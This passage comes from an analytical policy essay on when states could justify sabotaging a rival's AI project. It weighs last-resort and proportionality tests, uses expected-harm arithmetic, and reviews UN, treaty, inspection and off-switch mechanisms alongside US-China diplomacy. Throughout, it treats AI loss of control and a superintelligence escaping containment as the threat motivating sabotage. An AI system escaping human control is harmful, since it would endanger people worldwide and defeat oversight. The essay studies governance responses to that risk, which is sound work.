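The answer is clearest for the criterion of last resort. A has time to tell B what it has seen, ask for an inspection and threaten economic penalties. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If A has tried nothing of this kind, an air strike today would fail the test. The answer could change by the eleventh week, because A is allowed to skip an option it has good reason to think would fail.

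The panel wrote about exhausting "non-military" options, and a secret operation by an intelligence agency might count as one. A could then read the criterion as an instruction to sabotage the cluster secretly before bombing it. Criteria written for AI would therefore have to apply the last-resort test to every kind of sabotage.

The criterion of proportional means also gives a fairly firm answer, because an air strike would destroy the hospitals' patient records along with the training work. If A can disrupt the training alone, the strike is larger than necessary. Whether it can is partly a factual question that engineers could settle, though A may not know how closely the hospital systems depend on the rest of the cluster. An official could also argue that covert disruption would achieve too little, and that the strike is therefore the smallest action that would work.

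Proper purpose is harder to judge because any government's motives are hard to see. Outsiders could at least check whether A has a similar project at home. If a company in A will begin its own recursion in the same three months, A will struggle to show that its main purpose is to prevent recursion.

Seriousness depends mostly on A's own beliefs. A recursion that ended in catastrophe would certainly be grave enough, but the criterion also requires the danger to be clear. The panel wanted credible evidence of both capability and specific intent. A might have good evidence of capability from its spies and the size of the rival's cluster. But if A fears a loss of control, it will find no evidence of intent, because nobody intends one. Read literally, the panel's approach would rule out sabotage to prevent a loss of control, which is the better of the two reasons for it. A published test for AI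 would need to treat an accident and a bid for dominance separately.

The balance of consequences depends even more on A's estimates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 60% chance that the recursion begins on time, and that a catastrophe and a war would each do 1,000 units of harm. Covert disruption would prevent 30% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, do 2 units of direct harm and carry a 2% risk of war, so its expected harm is 2 + 20 = 22 units. An air strike would prevent 70% of the catastrophes, but it would do 10 units of direct harm, partly to patients, and carry a 30% risk of war, so its expected harm is 10 + 300 = 310 units.

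The remaining number is the chance that a recursion, once it starts, ends in catastrophe. The table shows what three officials would conclude if they disagreed only about this number.

| Chance that a recursion ends in catastrophe | Expected loss if A waits | Covert disruption (expected cost 22) | Air strike (expected cost 310) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | Prevents 18, so fails | Prevents 42, so fails |
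| 20% | 120 | Prevents 36, so passes | Prevents 84, so fails |
| 80% | 480 | Prevents 144, so passes | Prevents 336, so passes |

Covert disruption meets this criterion if the probability of loss of control is above about 12%, and an air strike meets it above about 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control the likely default if AI recursively improves itself at full speed under today's safeguards, so an official who agreed with them could use this criterion to justify even an air strike.

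Such an official should still prefer covert disruption, which scores 122 units better than waiting, while the strike scores only 26 better. On these figures the strike never beats covert disruption, even if every recursion ends in catastrophe. The strike becomes the best choice only if covert disruption is unavailable or has already failed, which might happen quite often. David Abecassis of MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it.

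At the start of the three months, the five criteria fairly firmly rule out the air strike, because A has not tried other options and a smaller action is available. They give a firm answer on covert disruption only if A applies the last-resort test to it. Otherwise, the answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

### Rivals who stop just short, and thresholds that age

A rival that knows the limit can go right up to it. That is a serious problem if the limit is close to the point of danger, but a government can set it lower. Suppose a project becomes dangerous when AI leads 90% of the research, and A publishes a limit of 60%. A company in B that stops at 59% has done what A wanted. B must give up a good deal of harmless and profitable work to stay under the lower limit, and will probably want something in return. But B also gains some protection, because it knows that A has no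 stated reason to attack a project that stays below 60%.

A company could also evade the limit by having employees approve work that AI has done alone. A government could add a clause covering any arrangement with the same effect, as tax law does, but it would then again have to judge for itself which arrangements were genuine.

Thresholds also go out of date. If a government had set its limit at 10% in February 2026, believing that level was far off, it would have had to condemn Anthropic or change the limit by August, when the company's own estimate had reached 26%. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that progress in hardware and algorithms will make any deterrence regime temporary.

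Regulators already deal with this problem by revising their thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it lets the European Commission change that threshold. But a company wrongly classified under the Act faces extra paperwork and can challenge the decision in court. A state that revised its own criteria for sabotage could change them just enough to include a rival's project.

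Revising the criteria on fixed dates, with published reasons and advance notice, would make this harder. But the notice period has to be short enough to be useful. Six months' notice would not help A with a recursion it expected in three months. Frequent revision also makes it more likely that someone in B will miss the latest version.

### Whether a self-judging standard binds anyone

The most serious objection is that a government can publish any criteria it likes and then declare that they have been met. At Nuremberg, defence lawyers argued that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall a British landing, and that Germany alone could decide whether this had been necessary. The judges rejected both claims and said that international law can be enforced only if a court can ultimately examine a plea of self-defence, but they were able to examine Germany's plea because it had lost the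 war.

An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* argues that a threatened state has to decide for itself whether to act, because nobody else can do so in time, but that an impartial body should later decide whether the action was legal. A self-judging standard leaves out that later review.

Governments can keep a published criterion and change its meaning. In *New Imminence in the Time of Obama*, Erakat describes how the Obama administration did this with "imminent". President Obama oversaw 53 drone strikes in his first year, more than George W. Bush had in eight years. His administration called such strikes self-defence against attacks that were inevitable but uncertain in time and place. International law had recognized only a narrow right to strike before an attack, and Erakat argues that the new usage widened it. The word "imminent" had been public since the nineteenth century, but that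 did not prevent the strikes or the change in meaning.

This is good evidence that an open-ended standard only weakly constrains a powerful government. A precise number is harder to reinterpret. Officials can argue that an attack with no known date is imminent, but they can't credibly argue that 40% is more than half. They could still lie about the figure or choose a way of measuring it that favors their case.

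The better reply is to make the criteria reciprocal, so that a state may use against others only a test that it accepts for itself. The United States would then have to think carefully before publishing a limit of, say, 30% on research led by AI, because Anthropic was close to that in August. To adopt that limit, it would have to restrain its own companies first. The rule would therefore constrain American policy before any attack, which might explain why no government has been keen to publish a number.

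Reciprocity depends on rivals being able to respond in kind. If A ignores its own criteria, B can stop following them too, and A loses the restraint it hoped to get from B. A much stronger A might accept that loss. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, neither should want to abandon it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a workable pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without trust. But she makes restraint conditional on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained. B can learn from published criteria what A has promised, but would still need a way to check whether A was keeping to it.

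Published criteria may have more effect inside a government than between governments. An official who doubts that a foreign project is dangerous can ask which of the criteria it meets, which is easier than telling a president that his fears are exaggerated. The criteria would have the least effect where officials are afraid to disagree.

### Evidence that a government cannot show

A government that strikes first needs "proof of something that hasn't yet happened", as Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* puts it. If its evidence comes from a spy inside a rival's AI company, it can't show that evidence to anyone without endangering the spy. Published criteria would be of limited use in that case, because outsiders would know what the government had to prove but not whether it had proved it.

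Disclosure can expose bad evidence quickly. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA its documents about Iraq's alleged attempt to buy uranium from Niger, a claim American officials had relied on for months. Within weeks the agency announced that the documents were not authentic. The invasion went ahead anyway, but the public learned about the bad evidence without having to wait for an archive to open.

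Where early disclosure is too dangerous, a government could record its reasons under each criterion before it acts and publish the record later. Officials would then have to commit to an account before they knew the outcome. American law already requires the State Department to publish the main record of foreign policy decisions within 30 years, though it often misses the deadline. A record published after 30 years is useful to historians, but the prospect of it would hardly worry an official deciding on sabotage now. A delay of two or three years would worry the official more but protect fewer secrets.

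Later disclosure also means admitting the attack. Oakley thinks a state that uses force owes its own people and the rest of the world a thorough explanation, including the intelligence it relied on. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can work even if nobody can trace the sabotage. A government that accepted a duty to explain its attacks would give up permanently deniable sabotage, so its willingness to accept that duty would be a fair test of whether it took its criteria seriously.

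### What governments have published

No state appears to have published criteria for sabotaging a foreign AI project. The red lines and thresholds in this debate come from researchers and think tanks.

The United States may say more soon. In autumn 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Its remit reportedly includes how people should report AI incidents and how Washington should respond to them. Officials who write a test for incidents at American companies could reuse part of it for suspicious projects in China, though the two cases differ.

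On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

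## Whether an international body or agreement could make the decision

A government that publishes its criteria still decides for itself whether a rival's project has met them. It could hand part of that decision to the United Nations, a group of allies, or a body the rivals set up by treaty. Someone would still have to find out what a suspect project was doing and authorize action against it, and much would depend on who could block that action.

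### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council already has the legal power to call an AI project dangerous and order every country to respond. The UN Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to international peace. The Council has applied that phrase to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could presumably also apply it to an AI project that seemed about to escape control. It could then impose sanctions or authorize force.

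A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The United States and China are permanent members, so each could block action against its own companies. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

In practice, the UN Security Council could act only against a project that no permanent member wanted to protect. That power might still be useful. Between 2006 and 2017, for example, the United States, China and Russia repeatedly voted for sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. But in March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions. A permanent member can therefore stop the UN from collecting evidence as well as from acting on it.

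The Council has no AI inspectors, though it could create a team, as it did for Iraq. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Council in November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. But the panel reviews evidence about AI in general, and it can't demand entry to a data centre or rule on a particular project.

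The permanent members don't seem eager to go further. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that at a Council meeting on AI in September, the French foreign minister called for common rules and stronger oversight within the UN. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls. Given these positions, a proposal for UN inspections of AI companies would probably fail before anyone asked the Council to condemn a project.

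If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under a 1950 procedure. It can recommend action, including force, but can't order it. Since 2022, the Assembly has also had to debate any veto within ten working days. Countries without frontier AI could then tell the United States or China what they thought of a project that might endanger them too. But many of those countries depend on one of the two for trade or security, so their votes would not be entirely independent.

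### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate" their agreements.

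The Baruch Plan had a good answer to the problem of establishing whether a country was cheating. It was based on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, whose advisers doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a country cheating in its own plants. If an international authority ran the plants, a government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant, and everyone would know. Acheson thought Baruch's punishment clause added little, because the only way to punish a great power was to go to war with it.

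The Soviet Union objected to how the decision would be made. Most UN members at the time sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union would have been judged largely by its rival's supporters. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the system was working, while other countries gave up trying to build their own. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and keeping the veto. Baruch's plan passed the commission in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

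The veto may not have been decisive. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and probably wouldn't have let foreigners run Soviet uranium mines under any voting rule. But his government's objection would apply equally to an AI authority in which one side could count on a majority.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar modern proposal, an international consortium that would lead AI development, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. They list it as a variant of the monopoly strategy and note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project. Members would know what the consortium's own project was doing, but if China or the United States stayed out, that country would see the consortium as a very large rival.

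### Making an accuser answer for its mistakes

The invasion of Iraq led the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane to propose that states should have to answer for their judgment both before and after they use preventive force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they accept that a state may sometimes be justified in using force before an attack is imminent, if there is a serious risk of massive human rights violations.

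Under their proposal, the state would first present its evidence to the Security Council and accept limits on what it could do. After the action, an impartial commission would enter the country and compare its findings with the state's claims. If the state had been wrong, it would pay a penalty, such as compensation. If it had been right, the countries that had opposed it would have to share the costs. If the Council was blocked, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would apply the same rules.

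Penalties would address a weakness in the earlier worked example, where an official who feared a large enough loss could justify almost anything. Let *p* again be the chance of danger, *L* the loss from inaction and *C* the cost of sabotage, and suppose the government must also pay a penalty *F* if the project turns out to be harmless. It should now act only when

*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*,

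which is the same as *p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*).

If *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 1, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 0.1% to 16.75%, just above the 15.5% chance that a flagged project in that example was dangerous. The government would now leave the project alone, even though its officials fear it as much as before.

The penalty works less well if officials fear a larger loss or expect not to be caught. The threshold falls to about 2% if they put the loss at 10,000, or if the loss stays at 1,000 but there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will trace the sabotage. Buchanan and Keohane designed their scheme for open military action, but the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are covert.

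The commission would also have a harder job than the inspectors who searched Iraq for weapons, because the danger of an AI project often lies in what it would have become. Buchanan and Keohane's approach could still work if the accuser had to make checkable claims, for example that AI led 60% of a company's research or that its systems had escaped from a test. The commission could examine the company's records and say whether those claims were true. It would still need the company's cooperation and someone able to penalize a superpower.

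At least once, a powerful country has complied with an international tribunal's ruling against it. In 1872 five arbitrators, appointed by the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil, ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for failing to stop private shipyards from supplying warships to the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain, then the world's leading naval power, paid. The case resembles a complaint that a government has failed to control its AI companies. But Britain and the United States had agreed in advance on the rules the arbitrators would apply, and the harm had already happened.

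### A coalition of one side's friends

The democratic coalition is the weakest part of Buchanan and Keohane's proposal when the dispute is between the United States and China. Most powerful democracies are American allies that rely on the United States for defence and intelligence, and many of their companies use American AI. They would have reason to favour the United States whether Washington accused a Chinese project or Beijing accused an American one.

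A coalition of democracies that needed a large majority might well have refused to authorize the invasion of Iraq, which France, Germany and Canada all opposed. Buchanan and Keohane could also say that free newspapers and elections make democratic governments easier to hold to account for a bad decision. Both points are fair, but a coalition with good procedures can still lack independent evidence. If ten governments rely on the same American intelligence report, their votes add little evidence about the Chinese project beyond what the report contains.

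China also has reason to distrust such coalitions. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop abuses in Kosovo, without authorization from the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed the bombing. An independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. During the campaign, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said the strike was a mistake caused by faulty information about the building.

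China could form a coalition of its own. The two coalitions could then reach opposite verdicts on the same project, and each rival could claim international approval for its attack. A coalition might improve a decision about a small country if the coalition's members had little stake in the outcome. In a contest between superpowers, a coalition's decision would mostly reflect which side its members were on.

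### Inspections, AI verifiers and joint off-switches

Rivals could instead agree to inspect each other. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use inspections to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check for hidden military deployments. A data centre is harder to check than an airfield, because an inspector who learns enough to judge a project may also learn how to copy it.

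One proposal, which its proponents call speculative, is to use an AI system as the inspector. It would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying, or perhaps only whether it was making new destabilizing models. Engineers could erase the AI after the inspection so that it retained no trade secrets, which is impossible with a human inspector.

The verifier would still need a definition of "destabilizing", and whoever wrote it would be making much of the judgment that MAIM otherwise leaves to each state. That would be an improvement if both governments wrote the definition together, before either knew whose project would meet it. They would also have to be sure that neither had tampered with the verifier and that the company being checked had disclosed everything. If the verifier reported only "not compliant", an accused company would find it hard to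 appeal.

The rules on who can demand an inspection also matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organization's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so no single country can block it. But no member has ever made such a demand, and even a strong right to inspect is of little use if governments are unwilling to make the accusation.

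Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches as a multilateral alternative to sabotage. Their effect depends greatly on how many states must agree before anyone can use one. Suppose that countries A, B and C share a switch for a project in A. A never agrees to use it. B and C each agree to use it on a dangerous project 90% of the time and on a harmless one 10% of the time, independently of each other.

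| Who must agree | Harmless project switched off | Dangerous project switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Any one country | 19% | 99% |
| Any two countries | 1% | 81% |
| All three countries | Never | Never |

If any one country can use the switch, the most suspicious country decides, and the result is close to MAIM but without missile strikes. If all three must agree, A has a veto. Requiring two gives the best balance here, but only if C decides independently. If C always follows B, then B decides alone, and a tenth of harmless projects are shut down. A workable switch between the United States and China would therefore need a third party that both accepted as independent.

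Rivals have sometimes resolved accusations without an outside judge. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model of deliberate mutual vulnerability, had only a joint commission for complaints. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the border areas where the treaty allowed such radars. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States accused it of a violation and kept pressing until the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach in 1989. The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar. The United States had judged the breach correctly by itself, and neither side attacked. But the admission came six years after the discovery, and an intelligence recursion might take only months.

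### A treaty against superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. They argue that without verification, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret, and that without the threat of force, states would break the treaty. In 2025, MIRI researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that tries to provide both verification and the threat of force.

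A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to be reported beforehand. Members would also place any cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring, and ban research that moved towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify.

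The training limit would largely remove the need to judge whether each project is dangerous. The negotiators would decide that once for everyone when they set the limit, and inspectors would then only have to find out whether someone had exceeded it. The treaty would stop a great many harmless projects along with the dangerous ones. The research ban would require more judgment, because the same work on efficient training could make a chatbot cheaper or help someone cheat on the treaty.

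A technical body created by the treaty would track chips, inspect sites and investigate suspected breaches. But a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also decide for itself to take what the draft calls "protective actions", which range up to sabotage and military attack. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to explain its action publicly as soon as security allowed, and the treaty's executive council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

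This arrangement is much better than MAIM's self-judging standard, because members would have agreed on the limits, shared information about chips and accepted a review. But one state could still attack based on its own reading of the evidence. The drafters allowed this because requiring every member to agree would give the accused a veto, and a vote might come too late. They also can't ensure that a member that suffers a mistaken attack will keep its promise not to retaliate.

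Countries outside the treaty would face its enforcement without having a say in it. Members would restrict non-members' access to advanced chips, and the protective actions could target any state, member or not. This follows Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal. As MIRI describes it, members should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement.

### Consent and the states that never gave it

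Enforcing a treaty is easier to justify against a country that has joined it, because that country agreed to its limits and inspections. Iran's accusers, for example, could point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a member can accept a rule and still dispute an accusation that it broke the rule, so it matters who finds the facts. Members can also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

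Consent must also be freely given, which complicates the idea in MAIM of using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening force. Threatening an air strike would count as a threat of force, though threatening a cyberattack might not. Abecassis adds that if states can't yet see which projects are dangerous, they might have to threaten other assets to get inspectors in. Other governments would have reason to resist this as blackmail, and the results of such inspections would need a great deal of checking before anyone should trust them.

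Under the same convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a country that hasn't agreed to it. If the United States, China and fifty others voted to allow sabotage of data centres in a non-member, that country would keep its legal right to be left alone. The members would need some other justification, such as self-defence.

The drafters could reply that people in other countries haven't consented to being killed by an AI system that escapes from a non-member's data centre. This argument is strong and doesn't depend on the treaty. If a loss of control is likely, a government can't make the risk acceptable to its neighbours by refusing to sign. But the argument supports action only if the danger exists, which a non-member can still dispute. It also gives members no justification for attacking a project out of fear of losing their lead.

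A treaty can help with this last problem if its members obey the same limits. The MIRI draft would stop frontier training in the United States and China first, so an attack on a third country would not put either of them further ahead in training. Non-members would have a much stronger complaint if the treaty let its founders continue training. Their complaint would also be stronger if the founders refused to admit them on equal terms or kept the benefits of existing AI to themselves.

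### Restraint and resilience

RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's progress in AI, so that there is less need to judge which projects are dangerous enough to sabotage. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but he sees the promises as a base for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

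He is less worried about a sudden bid for supremacy than MAIM's proponents are. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one state complete power. He thinks a series of separate threats is more likely, such as an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Sabotaging the other superpower's data centres would do little about most of these threats, whereas better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help regardless of who caused them.

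Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, since the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. He would protect American AI by dispersing, hiding and hardening it so that nobody could hope to disable it.

That advice conflicts with most of the arrangements above. Inspectors can't easily check an AI project that its government has hidden, and Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as evidence of hostile intent if a state hardened its projects and refused transparency. Mazarr does want the United States to be open about its intentions, but China might struggle to tell whether hidden data centres were meant to survive an attack or to win the race.

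Frelinger and Mueller differ from Mazarr mainly in asking little of China. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. The United States could follow it without a treaty or a common definition of danger, and its officials would keep their options open however AI developed.

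In the worked example's terms, resilience lowers *L*, the loss a government expects if it leaves a rival's project alone. Having to break a promise not to preempt would raise *C*, the loss from attacking. Both changes raise the level of proof a government needs before it attacks. Without a penalty for error, a government would leave the flagged project alone only if it thought *L* was less than about 6.5 times *C*. A government that expected subjugation or extinction would need an enormous improvement in its defences before its estimate of *L* fell that low.

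So these strategies depend on a country being able to withstand the effects of AI. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, they are probably the best available, because officials could wait for better evidence and survive being wrong. Waiting would be much more dangerous if a recursion could produce a strategic monopoly within months. The strategies also offer less protection against a loss of control, since hardening an American data centre would not contain a superintelligence that had escaped from a Chinese one. Governments would still have to judge how fast their rivals were moving, if only to decide how much resilience they needed.

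### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. During trade talks in September, US and Chinese officials held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the first dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

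The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models. This could eventually matter in judging whether a project is dangerous enough to sabotage, because if American and Chinese testers measured a model in the same way, their governments might at least agree on what it could do.

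The incident channel has a narrower purpose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. Nobody has said publicly that either side can use the channel to question a rival's project. The governments also haven't said what counts as serious, who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

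Even a good channel works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused. An AI incident spreading across borders would give both sides a stronger reason to talk, but they would also be suspicious of each other.

The Shenzhen agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions applies to major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A person would therefore have to take part in a decision to bomb a data centre. The agreement doesn't specify which person, or what evidence they would need. A covert cyberattack might not count as a major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has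 explained how the agreement will work.

In the Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account describes no body or procedure for this. Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accept no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI and Anthropic run two of the projects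 a rival would be most likely to worry about, so even modest outside testing of them could be useful. But the signatories who did the testing would have no authority to stop a project.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and credible, independent oversight. He also said the Council had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilizing international peace. If countries built such a framework, someone other than a rival could establish the facts about a suspect project. Guterres leaves office at the end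 of December, so his successor would have to persuade countries to build it.

The United States is the main obstacle. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China is friendlier to the UN. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, and that China opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. Sabotaging a Chinese data centre would presumably be such a violation. But China gives up little by favouring the UN, since it could veto any Security Council action against its own projects.

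None of these initiatives gives anyone the power to label an AI project dangerous. Once the new channel is running, Washington could use it to warn Beijing if an American company had an accident like the one at Hugging Face in July. Beijing could ask questions, but it would have no right to send inspectors and no neutral body to ask for a ruling, so it would have to judge the danger itself.
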